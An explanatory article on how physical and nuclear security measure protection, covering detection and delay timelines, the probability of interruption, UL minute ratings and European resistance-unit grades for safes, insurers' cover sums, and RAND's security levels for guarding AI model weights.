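# Timed delay ratings and probability of interruption in physical and nuclear security

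## What delay, detection and response mean

Physical security is the work of keeping intruders away from things worth stealing or wrecking, such as cash, weapons, secret papers and nuclear material. Much of it consists of rules requiring, for example, a fence of a given height or a lock of a given type. Some fields also put a number on the protection. Safe makers sell doors rated by how many minutes they resist tools, and operators of nuclear sites estimate the chance that guards will reach an intruder before the intruder finishes. Both numbers are based on the same timeline. An intruder starts work, and at some point a sensor or a person detects them. The defence works if responders can then arrive in less time than the intruder still needs to finish.

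The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) divides physical protection into detection, delay and response. Detection begins when a sensor fires or a guard reports something odd, and ends when someone has investigated the cause and concluded that the threat is real. Delay is whatever slows the intruder on the way to the target, mostly walls, doors and locks, though guards can add to it. Response is the effort to interrupt and then defeat the intruder. The agency assumes that an intruder can eventually get through any barrier, so barriers can only delay them.

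Delay matters because few sites can keep a guard force large enough to post someone beside every asset. The chapter *Access Delay* in the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* starts from this constraint: if the guards are elsewhere, something has to hold the intruder until they arrive.

### Why the clock starts at detection

Suppose a shop's safe can hold out for 30 minutes against thieves with power tools, and a guard needs 20 minutes to reach it. If the alarm sounds at minute 0, when the thieves start drilling, the guard arrives at minute 20, and the thieves still have 10 minutes of work left. If the alarm sounds at minute 15, the guard arrives at minute 35, five minutes after the thieves have opened the safe. The first 15 minutes of delay don't help in the second case because the guard isn't on the way yet.

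By the same arithmetic, an owner can spend money on delay without giving responders more time. If the owner adds a second door in front of the safe that takes 20 minutes to get through, but leaves the alarm where it was, so that it still sounds 15 minutes into the attack on the safe, the extra 20 minutes are over before anyone is alerted.

| Arrangement | Total delay | Delay left when the alarm sounds | Guard arrives | Result |
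|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe alone, alarm at the first touch | 30 min | 30 min | minute 20 | 10 min to spare |
| Safe alone, alarm 15 min into the work | 30 min | 15 min | minute 35 | 5 min late |
| Extra door, alarm still 15 min into the safe | 50 min | 15 min | minute 55 | 5 min late |
| Extra door, alarm at the first touch of that door | 50 min | 50 min | minute 20 | 30 min to spare |

In the third row, the thieves work for 50 minutes and the guard arrives exactly as late as before. Moving the sensor to the outer door might cost far less than the door did, and it would make all 50 minutes available for the response.

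Practitioners treat it as a rule without exceptions that delay counts only after detection. The American Department of Defense applies this rule to every physical security strategy. In *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), its design criteria for alarms, access control and cameras, the timeline of delay and defeat begins only when a device or a human observer detects the adversary. Sandia (2024), the American nuclear weapons laboratory that has tested sensors and barriers for decades, states in a slide presentation that "There is no delay without detection." Early detection, long delay and a fast response can stop an intruder before they touch the asset, but the Department of Defense warns that this may be very expensive. For less valuable assets, its designers expect to stop the intruder only after some access, and accept that the asset may be damaged.

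Sandia counts an alarm as detection only after an operator has looked at the video and decided whether a threat exists. Response time therefore runs from the alarm to the arrival of people able to stop the intruder. Of the guard's 20 minutes in the example, perhaps three go on assessment and 17 on travel. If the assessment takes 15 minutes instead, the guard arrives at minute 32, two minutes late, even with a perfect sensor. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) defines the detection probability, P_D, as the probability that a sensor detects the intruder multiplied by the probability that the assessment is correct. If a sensor detects nine intruders in ten and the operator judges nine alarms in ten correctly, P_D is about 0.8.

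An adversary path is the ordered series of barriers and tasks between the outside of a site and the target, such as climbing the fence, crossing the yard, breaching the wall and opening the container. According to the American military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, the total delay on a path is the time to get through each barrier plus the time to move between them, counted from the first point of detection. For theft, the total also includes the time to get out, whereas a saboteur may be finished at the target. The handbook generally advises that total delay should equal the guards' response time, which leaves no margin. The IAEA counts a chance of detection as timely only if the response takes less time than the intruder still needs to finish.

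The critical detection point is the last point on the path at which detection is still timely. In the example, it lies just before minute 10 of the attack on the safe. A sensor beyond that point cannot help the guard arrive in time, though it may help the police afterwards.

How an intruder gets in affects when, or whether, the intruder is detected and the response begins. People who guard secret documents distinguish forced entry, which leaves obvious damage, from covert entry, which leaves traces an inspection can find, and surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace a normal inspection would find. Opening a lock surreptitiously may take hours, but without a sensor no response begins during that time. Interference with the alarm system can have the same effect, and the IAEA advises evaluators to include cases in which an attack on the computer network sends falsified alarm data or camera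 pictures to the control room. Delay also depends on how the secret material is stored. Closed storage keeps it in an approved, locked container, while open storage leaves it out in a protected room, where an intruder who gets in faces no further barrier.

### A rating describes an object, a probability describes a site

A product rating describes how one object withstands a stated attack. Testers attack a specimen of the safe or door with a fixed set of tools and record how long it lasts. Many count only the time a tool is working on the specimen, called net working time, so the same job can take longer on the wall clock if the attackers pause to rest or change a blade. European testers weight the minutes by the power of the tool and express the result in resistance units (RU). In each case the rating depends on the object, the tools and the people using them, but not on the alarm or the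 guard's distance from the safe.

A system probability depends on the site, the path and the response force. The main one is the probability of interruption, P_I. Sandia's record for *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, a program for the IBM personal computer, defines P_I as the chance that the response force will arrive before the adversary has completed the task. The program calculates P_I for one path at a time.

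The same safe can have a very different P_I in different places. In a town shop with a guard five minutes away and an alarm that sounds at the first touch, its P_I is high. In a farmhouse 40 minutes from the nearest guard, with the same alarm, its P_I is close to zero. The safe is rated at 30 minutes in both places, but that delay is too short to help at the farmhouse unless the guard's journey is also shortened.

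P_I is a probability rather than a yes or no because most of the factors that determine it vary. Sensors sometimes miss people, and guards may be slower on the night shift than on the day shift. The IAEA's example of good testing is three response exercises, one for each shift. If every duration were fixed, P_I would be the probability that something detects the intruder at or before the critical detection point. Analysts calculate that probability by combining the detection probabilities of the sensors up to that point.

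An intruder may also choose among many paths into a site. The IAEA works through an imaginary facility with a fence and a gate on the perimeter and two walls and two doors further in, which makes eight routes to the target. Analysts calculate P_I for each route, and the lowest is the site's P_I. This is another reason a rating cannot be used as a probability. A door that resists tools for an hour adds little protection if the wall beside it gives way in five minutes.

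The IAEA defines interruption as the arrival of enough trained and equipped responders at the right place in time. The chance that they then stop the intruder is the probability of neutralization, P_N. The effectiveness of the whole system is the probability of interruption, P_I, multiplied by P_N. Two guards who arrive early and face eight armed attackers have interrupted the attack but may well lose. The state decides what kind of attackers to plan for. In nuclear security it does so through a design-basis threat (DBT), an official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. Neither probability includes deterrence, because both assume an attack already under way. The IAEA acknowledges that deterrence is hard to measure and warns operators against treating a lack of past attacks as proof of it.

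Ratings and other measured times feed into the probability of interruption (P_I). Evaluators collect test results in what the IAEA calls a data library, add up the times for the tasks on a path, and use the totals in the model. Where a test would be dangerous, destructive or too expensive, they use simulation, and where data are lacking, they may ask experts for a value. A P_I of 0.95 can therefore rest on a hundred sensor trials and one specialist's estimate of a wall's delay time, and the figure alone doesn't show which inputs were measured. The IAEA describes the output of path analysis as simplified estimates. A low P_I is a good reason to fix a path, but the sources of the inputs are worth checking when it is high.

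### Levels without minutes or odds

This way of stating protection has become relevant to artificial intelligence because developers now have strong reasons to guard their models' weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up most of a trained model, stored as files that anyone with sufficient access can copy. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how to protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. It focused on weights because they concentrate the cost of everything that went into training, and it cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's design and enough computing power to run it. Most of the 38 ways RAND lists to get at the weights are digital, but the list includes evading physical access controls, armed break-in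 and military takeover, so protecting the weights also depends on a data center's walls and guards.

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should resist. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, including hackers who attack at random. An SL2 system can likely thwart most opportunistic attacks by professionals who put in moderate effort or have no particular target. SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, with examples ranging from well-resourced terrorist organisations to disgruntled employees. SL4 covers standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies, of a kind they can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority. Each level includes all the measures listed for the levels below it. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously, as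 a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations. It judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one, though a draft standard for SL5 followed in 2026.

RAND's security levels are ordered categories. SL4 is stronger than SL3, but RAND does not specify how many minutes an intruder would need at either level or how likely the defenders are to stop one. It also gives no percentage for "likely". RAND describes its five attacker categories as thresholds along a continuum.

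While building the levels, RAND asked experts to score each of the 38 attack routes from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker, roughly according to how likely a single operation was to succeed. RAND then put measures against a given route into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on it. A score of 4 does not mean an 80 percent chance of success, because the scores are rounded impressions of expert opinion. They also assume that the victim is an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection, and each covers only one route, so they cannot be multiplied into a figure for a site that meets SL3 or SL4. The experts disagreed most where the stakes are highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

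RAND's benchmarks, the lists of measures it attaches to each level, do include some numbers. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. From SL4 upwards it also asks for a hardware cap on outbound bandwidth, which limits how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. The layer counts do not specify how long each layer would delay an intruder or what would detect one there, and RAND's overview of the levels sets no response time for the guards it calls for.

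## Safes and vault doors rated by minutes of tool attack

The label on a burglary safe sold in the United States gives its resistance to attack in minutes. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing organisation that started in Chicago in the 1890s with the backing of fire insurers, writes the standard for these safes, UL 687, and tests the safes by attacking them. The current edition, UL's *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), was reaffirmed as a national standard in 2020.

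### Reading the label

TL on a label stands for hand and power tools, TRTL adds cutting torches, and TXTL adds explosives as well. The number after the letters is the minutes of attack that the safe must resist. The suffix X6 means that testers attack all six sides. Without it, they spend the rated minutes on the door and front face only. UL (2009) lists these classes, along with one for deposit safes:

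| Label | What testers may use | Minutes | Where they attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Tools | 15 | Door and front face |
| TL-30 | Tools | 30 | Door and front face |
| TRTL-30 | Tools and torches | 30 | Door and front face |
| TL-15X6, TL-30X6 | Tools | 15, 30 | All six sides |
| TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 | Tools and torches | 15, 30, 60 | All six sides |
| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, torches and explosives | 60 | All six sides |

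A TL-30 safe must resist a wider range of tools than a TL-15 safe, and for twice as long. According to a dealer's comparison, Safe & Vault Store's *TL-15 vs TL-30*, testers attack a TL-15 door with hand tools, picks, portable electric tools, carbide drills and devices that apply pressure. For TL-30 they may also use abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. A TL-15 door might therefore give way to a power saw in three minutes and still meet its rating, because the TL-15 test doesn't include power saws.

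### What happens in a test

A TL-15 or TL-30 safe fails its test if testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. A hole that size, about two inches by three, is big enough to pull valuables out. The size varies by class, and Safe & Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings* gives a range of two to six square inches for safes and up to 96 for vaults.

Two people carry out the attack after studying the manufacturer's drawings, and the same dealer adds that they can take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works. *Testing Looks for Easy Way to Rob an ATM* (2019), by UL's testing company, UL Solutions, describes the same preparation for a cash machine, which has its own standard. Two laboratory staff first inspected the lock, hinges and door from the inside. One of UL's engineers explained that a break-in is sometimes an inside job, so the test assumes a burglar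 with inside knowledge. The two then opened the case with sledgehammers and electric drills in under 11 minutes. If testers open a machine this way, it goes back to its manufacturer for redesign.

The clock measures net working time. If a drill bit breaks, the clock stops until the testers replace the bit and resume drilling.

### How 30 minutes becomes an hour

Suppose two burglars need exactly 30 minutes of tool work to get through a door. They work in ten three-minute stretches, separated by nine two-minute pauses to change a bit or cutting wheel and clear away debris. They also spend ten minutes carrying in and setting up their equipment, and they stop once for five minutes because they hear a car outside.

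| Activity | Net working time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying in and setting up | 0 min | 10 min |
| Ten stretches of tool work | 30 min | 30 min |
| Nine pauses of two minutes | 0 min | 18 min |
| One stop to listen | 0 min | 5 min |
| Total | 30 min | 63 min |

If a sensor on the room's door raises the alarm as the attackers enter, the guards have 63 minutes. If the only sensor is on the safe and reacts to the first touch of a tool, the guards have 53 minutes, because the attackers have already had ten minutes to set up.

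The extra minutes are not guaranteed, however. A better-prepared crew with a spare drill ready for every change might cut each pause to 30 seconds, ignore the car, and get through the safe about 35 minutes after first touching it. A site that plans for guards to arrive within 30 minutes can treat the pauses as a margin, but it would be unwise to rely on them.

Opening a safe outside the laboratory often takes much longer. Safe & Vault Store's technicians, who open safes legally for customers, often need between one and eight hours. A dealer has some reason to quote long times, and its technicians don't have to finish before a guard arrives. Still, pauses alone can hardly account for such a large gap between their hours and the minutes on the label. UL's testers also have better information and working conditions than most people who attack a safe.

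### Gun safes and vault doors

The boxes that Americans call gun safes are mostly residential security containers, which UL tests under a different standard, UL 1037. Until 2016 it had one level, a five-minute attack with common hand tools. According to UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017), manufacturers wanted a way to set stronger products apart, and UL added two levels. The testing company Intertek reprinted the new clauses for its clients, and Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2019) gives these conditions:

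| Level | Minutes | Testers | Opening that counts as entry | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5 | One | Hole four inches across | Any surface |
| II | 10 | Two | Six square inches | Door or front face |
| III | 10 | Two | Two square inches | Door or body |

The Level II and Level III tests both allow ten minutes of net working time, but Level III is much harder to pass. Its testers may use cutting wheels and power saws, may attack the body as well as the door, and need to make an opening only a third as large. At Level I, the hammer may weigh no more than three pounds, hand tools may be no longer than 18 inches, and drill bits may be no larger than a quarter of an inch, so the test does not cover an attack with a long crowbar.

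UL 608, UL Standards & Engagement's *Burglary Resistant Vault Doors and Modular Panels*, covers vault doors and the prefabricated panels used to build a vault's walls, floor and ceiling. Its scope defines the classes by net working time against hand tools, electric tools and cutting torches. Class M is rated for 15 minutes, Class 1 for 30 minutes, Class 2 for one hour and Class 3 for two hours. The tests exclude explosives and the burning bar (thermal lance), according to the scope as reprinted by the vendor Lasting Safe.

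A Class 1 vault panel and a TL-30 safe are both rated for 30 minutes, but the ratings aren't equivalent. If defeating the vault panel requires a 96-square-inch opening, testers must remove 16 times the area that defeats the safe, and they are allowed to use torches. Rated time also doesn't rise in proportion to thickness. Diebold Nixdorf's *Modular Vaults*, a manufacturer's product page, lists panels three inches thick for Class M and four inches thick for Class 1, so in this range one more inch doubles the rated time.

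### What a pass establishes

UL was already timing attacks in the early 1920s. Harry Chase Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), a book about the laboratories, describes an engineer trying to silence a burglar alarm while an observer with a watch called "Time!" The gong rang after 50 seconds. A second method also failed, a third worked, and UL sent the alarm company a confidential report. To grade an alarm company's service, UL's engineers also went through its records and stayed with its patrols day and night to find the average time they took to answer an alarm. Safe & Vault Store dates UL's first burglary test of a safe to 1923 and its first test of a bank vault to 1925, which fits Brearley's account. By 1928, according to UL's *Engineering Progress* (2016), burglary protection had its own council, one of seven that oversaw UL's technical standards.

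Brearley also describes how UL tested safe-deposit boxes. Manufacturers sent them in sections of 20 to 50. The engineers devised several ways to break in and tried each on several boxes until they had entered every box. This kind of test can show how much results vary from box to box.

A modern minute rating records only that a door passed a threshold. A door that would have failed at minute 31 gets the same TL-30 label as one that would have held for three hours. The label gives no average time or spread, so someone who enters "30 minutes" into a site model is treating the pass threshold as the door's measured delay.

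The threshold also rests on few attempts. Safe & Vault Store counts more than 50 types of attack on a safe and says testers usually try two or three, and the residential clauses describe the tool attack on a single container. Suppose a design has a 30 percent chance of giving way within its rated time each time a competent pair attacks it. It would survive three independent attempts and earn the label about one time in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Real tests are stricter, because testers use the drawings to choose the attacks most likely to work. But three failed attempts can't establish that a fourth would fail, or that every safe from the same factory is as strong as the one tested.

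The computer scientist Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, treats safe ratings as guidelines for comparing products, not as limits on how long a break-in will take. A safe rated for 30 minutes may be opened sooner by someone with a better tool than the testers had, and it may take longer because few burglars will have conditions as good as the laboratory's. The ratings work as approximate minimum times only if tools do not improve, an assumption he calls perhaps tenuous.

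### Getting in without using up the minutes

Attack tools improve over time. Vault Structures' *Modular Vaults*, another manufacturer's page, states that each UL 608 class needs a fresh test every seven years, which lets UL update its methods. Retesting keeps the ratings of new products current, but a vault that a bank installed 30 years ago still has the label it earned against the tools available then.

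The lock has a separate rating because an intruder who finds the combination doesn't need to cut anything. A skilled person may be able to work out a mechanical lock's combination from its dial, and UL grades locks by how well they resist this. Blaze describes Group 1 locks as resisting an expert for at least 20 hours, Group 2M locks for up to two hours, and Group 2 locks as secure only against non-experts. In 2004 he found that the vast majority of commercial safes had Group 2 or unrated locks. Buyers seemed to accept this because Group 1 locks were more awkward to use, not because they cost much more.

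Manipulating a safe's combination lock is usually surreptitious entry, and the intruder can spread the work over several visits. An employee who is alone with the safe for 20 minutes each evening might open it within a week or two without triggering a sensor that reacts to drilling. The thickness of the door makes no difference. UL ties the lock's rating to the safe's rating to some extent. Its residential clauses require a Group 2M lock or an approved electronic one at Level II, and a Group 1 lock or its electronic counterpart at Level III. For a TL-15 safe, Safe & Vault Store's summary of the rules still lists Group 2 as acceptable.

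A safe's sides are often weaker than its door. Blaze observes that most successful forced attacks breach an unprotected side. If the body of an ordinary TL-15 or TL-30 safe isn't solid steel, it has to resist the TL-30 tools for only five minutes. An analyst calculating the delay on a path to a free-standing TL-30 safe should therefore enter five minutes, not 30, unless the safe has the X6 suffix or something else blocks access to its sides and back.

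Thieves can also take the whole safe away. They have pulled banks' cash machines off their bases with forklifts and pickup trucks, and usually opened them somewhere else. Once a machine is somewhere the guards don't know about, thieves can spread 15 minutes of tool work over a whole weekend. UL and the banks responded with rules for anchoring the machines. Under UL 687, a safe must weigh at least 750 pounds or come with anchoring instructions. Safe & Vault Store sells a TL-15 model that weighs about 450 pounds, so its 15 minutes of protection depend on the owner bolting it to the floor.

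### Why the rating is still useful

The best argument for a test is that manufacturers can weaken a product without changing an untested label. American dealers also sell "B-rate" safes, a name that by unwritten custom once implied a quarter-inch steel body and a half-inch door. As steel and shipping became more expensive, many manufacturers switched to eighth-inch steel and kept the name. No manufacturer can do that with TL-30, because the product has to survive the tool attack to earn the rating.

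UL also fixes the tools, the minimum opening, the number of testers and the way of counting time for every safe in a class, so a buyer can compare two makers' products directly. The testers' skill is harder to standardise. The residential clauses require "two experienced operators", and one experienced pair may be quicker than another. Safe & Vault Store notes that the same group of engineers usually does the UL 687 tests. This makes the results easier to compare, but a different team might reach a different verdict.

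The two testers study the safe's drawings before attacking it, so the rating does not depend on keeping the design secret. The rating is conservative for most owners, whose likely burglars have never seen the inside of that model.

Blaze points out that minutes are also the unit the designer of a whole site needs, but the safe trade expresses the value of an alarm in money. Based on conversations with insurers, Safe & Vault Store suggests a TL-15 safe for contents worth up to $100,000 without a burglar alarm and up to $200,000 with one.

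## European resistance units and the cash values insurers attach to them

European safes are labelled with a grade rather than a number of minutes. Testers attack the safe with tools, much as UL's testers do in the United States, but convert the result into resistance units (RU), a score that depends on both the tools and the time. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sets the rules in its standard EN 1143-1. The current edition, *Secure storage units* (2019), covers safes, the safes inside cash machines, and strongrooms, which are vaults that measure more than a metre inside in every direction. Insurers use the grades to decide how much cash or jewellery they will cover in a given safe.

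### How testers calculate a score

Each tool has a basic value and a coefficient. The basic value is a fixed number of RU that reflects how hard the tool is to obtain, carry to the site and operate, and how much skill it takes. The coefficient, in RU per minute, reflects noise, smoke, fumes and anything else that makes someone more likely to notice the burglary. One RU is the resistance that corresponds to one minute's work with a tool whose coefficient is 1 and whose basic value is 0.

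Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), a national version of the 2012 European edition, gives the formula:

Score in RU = (total minutes of tool use × highest coefficient among the tools used) + sum of the basic values of all the tools used

Suppose testers cut into a safe in eight minutes with a single power tool that has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 20. The score is 8 × 10 + 20 = 100 RU. (The tool values here and in the examples below are round numbers for illustration.)

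The highest coefficient applies to every minute, including those spent on quieter tools. Suppose the testers work for ten minutes with a hand tool that has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 5, then finish in two minutes with the power tool, which has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25. If each tool kept its own coefficient, the score would be 50 + 20 + 25 = 95 RU. Under the standard it is 12 × 10 + 25 = 145 RU, which can be enough for a higher grade. The testers have to look for the attack with the lowest score, and bringing in a power tool lowers the score only if it saves enough minutes to offset its basic value and the higher coefficient on all the other minutes.

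A timekeeper starts the clock when a tool touches the safe and stops it when the tool comes away. Freeing a jammed tool and toppling the safe to reach another side count as working time. Clearing debris and moving a drill stand do not, and neither does setting up a tool for the first time, because the basic value already allows for it. With two-handed hammers, the testers also count blows. In the lowest category of hammer, 60 direct blows make one minute, so slow swings don't make the safe look stronger.

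The team leader plans the attacks from the manufacturer's drawings, and the team may run trials first. No more than two people work on the safe at once. CEN warns that both the results and how well another team could repeat them depend on the testers' skill. The 2005 edition, published by the Slovenian standards body SIST as *Secure storage units* (2005), described machine-run tests as under development. The German testing company VdS still described them that way in its guidelines for the standard, *Wertschutzschränke, Wertschutzschränke für Geldautomaten, Wertschutzraumwandungen und Wertschutzraumtüren* (2021).

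### A hand-sized hole and an open door

Testers score a safe separately for partial and complete access. Partial access means they can push a test block through the hole they have made. The block may be round, square or rectangular, with a cross-section of about 125 square centimetres (19 square inches), which is large enough for a hand and roughly three times the hole that fails an American TL-30 safe. Complete access means that a much larger block fits through, about 30 by 33 centimetres in its rectangular form, or that the testers have removed the door or opened it at least 30 centimetres wide over most of its height. Strongrooms are scored only for complete access.

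The table gives the minimum scores for each grade. Safes go up to Grade X and strongrooms up to Grade XIII. The last column applies only to products with the optional EX mark for explosives.

| Grade | Partial access, safes (RU) | Complete access, safes and strongrooms (RU) | Left after an explosion, EX mark (RU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | no EX mark |
| I | 30 | 50 | no EX mark |
| II | 50 | 80 | 4 |
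| III | 80 | 120 | 6 |
| IV | 120 | 180 | 9 |
| V | 180 | 270 | 14 |
| VI | 270 | 400 | 20 |
| VII | 400 | 600 | 30 |
| VIII | 550 | 825 | 41 |
| IX | 700 | 1,050 | 53 |
| X | 900 | 1,350 | 68 |
| XI | strongrooms only | 2,000 | 100 |
| XII | strongrooms only | 3,000 | 150 |
| XIII | strongrooms only | 4,500 | 225 |

With the power tool from the first example, the 30 RU of a Grade 0 safe correspond to one minute of cutting, and the 4,500 RU of a Grade XIII strongroom to about seven and a half hours. Grade 0 and Grade I have the same minimum for a hand-sized hole, so Grade I guarantees more resistance only against thieves who need the door open. VdS's 2021 guidelines set the same tool-attack minimums for safes as the 2005 edition.

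EN 1143-1 requires a free-standing safe that weighs less than 1,000 kilograms to have at least one anchoring hole. The anchoring must withstand a pull of 50 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of five tonnes, up to Grade III and 100 kilonewtons from Grade IV. From Grade III upwards, the safe must have a hole for an alarm cable or a place prepared for the connection. Testers may not pick or manipulate the lock. A separate European standard, EN 1300, grades locks, and EN 1143-1 requires one graded lock up to Grade III and two from Grade IV.

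### Marks for explosives, core drills and gas

To earn the EX mark, a safe must keep a minimum resistance after an explosion. Testers set off a fixed charge, then attack the safe with tools to measure how much resistance is left. The minimum is about a twentieth of the complete-access score for the grade, so a Grade IV safe needs 9 RU. A burglar with the hand tool from the earlier example would use up those 9 RU in 0.8 minutes (0.8 × 5 + 5 = 9). The mark is therefore good evidence that the blast alone won't open the safe, but it guarantees very little delay afterwards. CEN made the test stricter in 2012 by ending the tool attack once testers have made a hand-sized hole, rather than when they have complete access.

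The CD mark indicates resistance to core drills, which cut out a cylinder of material with a diamond-edged tube. All safes from Grade IV to Grade X can qualify with 1,000 RU for partial access. For strongrooms, the 2005 edition required a minimum of 1,800 RU at Grade V, rising to 9,000 RU at Grade XIII. The 2012 edition restricts the mark to Grade VIII and above and requires at least 10,000 RU at each of those grades.

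The GAS mark, introduced in 2012, covers attacks in which thieves fill a cash machine with explosive gas. Cash-machine safes from Grade II to Grade VIII can carry it, and the resistance left after the explosion must reach the same minimum as for the EX mark. Cash machines are also weaker than ordinary safes because they need a slot for the money. A Grade II safe needs only 35 RU against an attack through a slot in use, compared with 50 RU anywhere else.

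In 2019 CEN added a mark called T2. *EN 1143-1*, a guide from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes it as covering more sophisticated tools and methods. VdS explains that the coefficients on the T2 list reflect how well a tool performs and how much noise and smoke it makes.

CEN is revising the standard again. According to BSI's notice of the proposal, *NWIP for the Revision of EN 1143-1:2019 Secure storage units*, attacks with hydraulic tools have become more common in recent years. They are not yet the main kind of attack, but the working group wants a test ready in case they increase. The revision would also add requirements for small safes, cover networked locks, and harmonise the rules for safe plinths, which currently vary between countries and laboratories. The draft, CEN's *Secure storage units* (2026), is open for public comment in Lithuania until 18 October 2026 and still has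 to go to a formal vote.

### When minutes and resistance units disagree

Resistance units depend on the tools used, so they can rank two safes in the opposite order from attack time alone. Suppose testers attack two safes until they gain complete access, each once with a hand tool (coefficient 5, basic value 5) and once with a power tool (coefficient 10, basic value 20).

| | Safe A | Safe B |
|---|---|---|
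| Hand tool | 20 min, 105 RU | 10 min, 55 RU |
| Power tool | 6 min, 80 RU | 8 min, 100 RU |
| Fastest attack | 6 min | 8 min |
| Lowest score | 80 RU | 55 RU |
| Grade on complete access | II | I |

Safe A gets the higher grade under EN 1143-1 because a burglar can open Safe B in ten minutes without making much noise. A laboratory that only timed the fastest attack would rank Safe B higher.

Which safe is better depends on the alarm. Suppose a sensor reacts to the first touch of a tool and a guard needs seven minutes to arrive. Burglars with the power tool open Safe A one minute before the guard arrives, but they are still working on Safe B. Safe A is better in a building without a sensor, where detection depends on a neighbour hearing something, because burglars must either work on it quietly for 20 minutes or make a lot of noise for six.

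The coefficient therefore includes a judgement about detection in what looks like a measure of delay. An analyst who calculates the probability of interruption needs the two separately. If the analyst treats RU as minutes and then adds a detection probability for noise, the noise counts twice. RU also can't be converted back into minutes from the label alone, because a score of 100 RU could come from eight minutes with the power tool or 19 minutes with the hand tool. The laboratory's test record lists the time spent with each tool, so a site designer who can get it from the manufacturer has the minutes. Even Wertheim, an Austrian safe maker, confuses RU with time on its web page *Resistance Grades for Safes*, which describes Grade II safes as having "a resistance period of 80 RU".

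The European Security Systems Association (ESSA), an industry body, gives the best defence of the European method in *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), which compares more than 50 burglary standards. ESSA acknowledges that minutes are easy to understand and suit a customer who knows how long the alarm response takes. But a rating in minutes does not distinguish a minute with a screwdriver from a minute with a heavy tool that may set off the alarm, or an attack that needs one cutting disc from one that needs several. ESSA's example is UL 291, the American standard for cash machines, which has two levels that both stand for 15 minutes. ESSA considers the second level at least four times as secure because its testers can use a different list of tools.

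ESSA's paper calls the weighted score the closest to reality of the five methods it compares, but offers no burglary data to support this, and its author sits on groups that write such standards. ESSA acknowledges that customers need an explanation to understand their safe's score. It also acknowledges that the values for each tool are subjective compromises between committee members, which slows down revisions, and that they go out of date as the risks change. VdS leaves the test methods out of its published guidelines for confidentiality. Its customer brochure explains that it weights heavy power tools and cutting torches much more than simple tools, but a buyer can't check the calculation. This may not matter much for comparing products, since every safe is scored with the same formula, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how long a particular door will hold.

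### What insurers will cover

Most owners use the grade to get insurance. Wertheim publishes recommended insurance sums for Austria and Germany, which are not binding on insurers. The sums depend on whether the safe is in a home or a business, and they double if the safe is connected directly to a certified burglar alarm.

| Grade | Home | Home, with alarm | Business | Business, with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
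| I | €65,000 | €130,000 | €20,000 | €40,000 |
| II | €100,000 | €200,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| III | €200,000 | €400,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| IV | €400,000 | €800,000 | €150,000 | €300,000 |
| IV with core-drill protection | by agreement | by agreement | €250,000 | €500,000 |
| V | by agreement | by agreement | €250,000 | €500,000 |
| V with core-drill protection | by agreement | by agreement | €375,000 | €750,000 |

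Wertheim puts insurance cover for a Grade 0 safe in a home at about €40,000. For businesses, a Grade IV safe with core-drill protection gets the same cover as a Grade V safe without it.

A German product sheet for a Grade I safe, *Wertschutzschrank EN I*, gives the same €65,000 for homes and €20,000 for businesses. It advises buyers to talk to their insurer because the sums vary with the risk, the use and the company. VdS recommends that manufacturers' instructions tell owners to agree the safe's location and fixing with their insurer to avoid jeopardizing their cover. Malaysia added an annex on insurance ratings to its version of the standard.

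The American sums that Safe & Vault Store suggests for a TL-15 safe also double with an alarm.

### What the sums measure

An insurer could in principle calculate these sums from expected losses. Suppose burglars attack the safe in one of every 200 shops each year and succeed one time in ten. The insurer expects one loss a year for every 2,000 shops. If each safe holds €100,000, the expected loss is €50 per shop a year. If an alarm halves the burglars' chance of success, the insurer can cover €200,000 per safe for the same expected loss.

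Wertheim's table would fit this calculation only if an alarm halved the risk for every grade, in both homes and businesses. That is hard to believe, because an alarm's value depends on the response, and the table doubles the sum however far away the nearest guard is. An alarm may also deter burglars who notice it, which would lower the risk even with a slow response, but there is no obvious reason for the total effect to always be a factor of two.

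The lower cover for businesses suggests that whoever set the sums considered risk. The recommended cover for a Grade III safe is €200,000 in a home and €100,000 in a shop, perhaps because burglars expect to find cash in a shop. But home cover is 3.25 times business cover at Grade I, twice at Grades II and III, and about 2.7 times at Grade IV, and nothing in the safes explains the variation. The sums don't follow the resistance scores closely either. For homes, the cover per RU of complete access rises from €1,300 at Grade I to about €2,200 at Grade IV. Wertheim points out that drilling a hand-sized hole takes about as long in a Grade 0 safe as in a Grade I safe. A thief who wants only jewellery may need nothing larger, yet the recommended cover is €25,000 higher for Grade I.

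The cash values are better understood as a market convention loosely related to risk. They indicate how much an insurer will usually cover before it asks for a better safe or an alarm, which is useful to a buyer who needs a policy. They don't give the probability that burglars will open the safe, and an analyst can't derive it without knowing how often burglars attack such safes.

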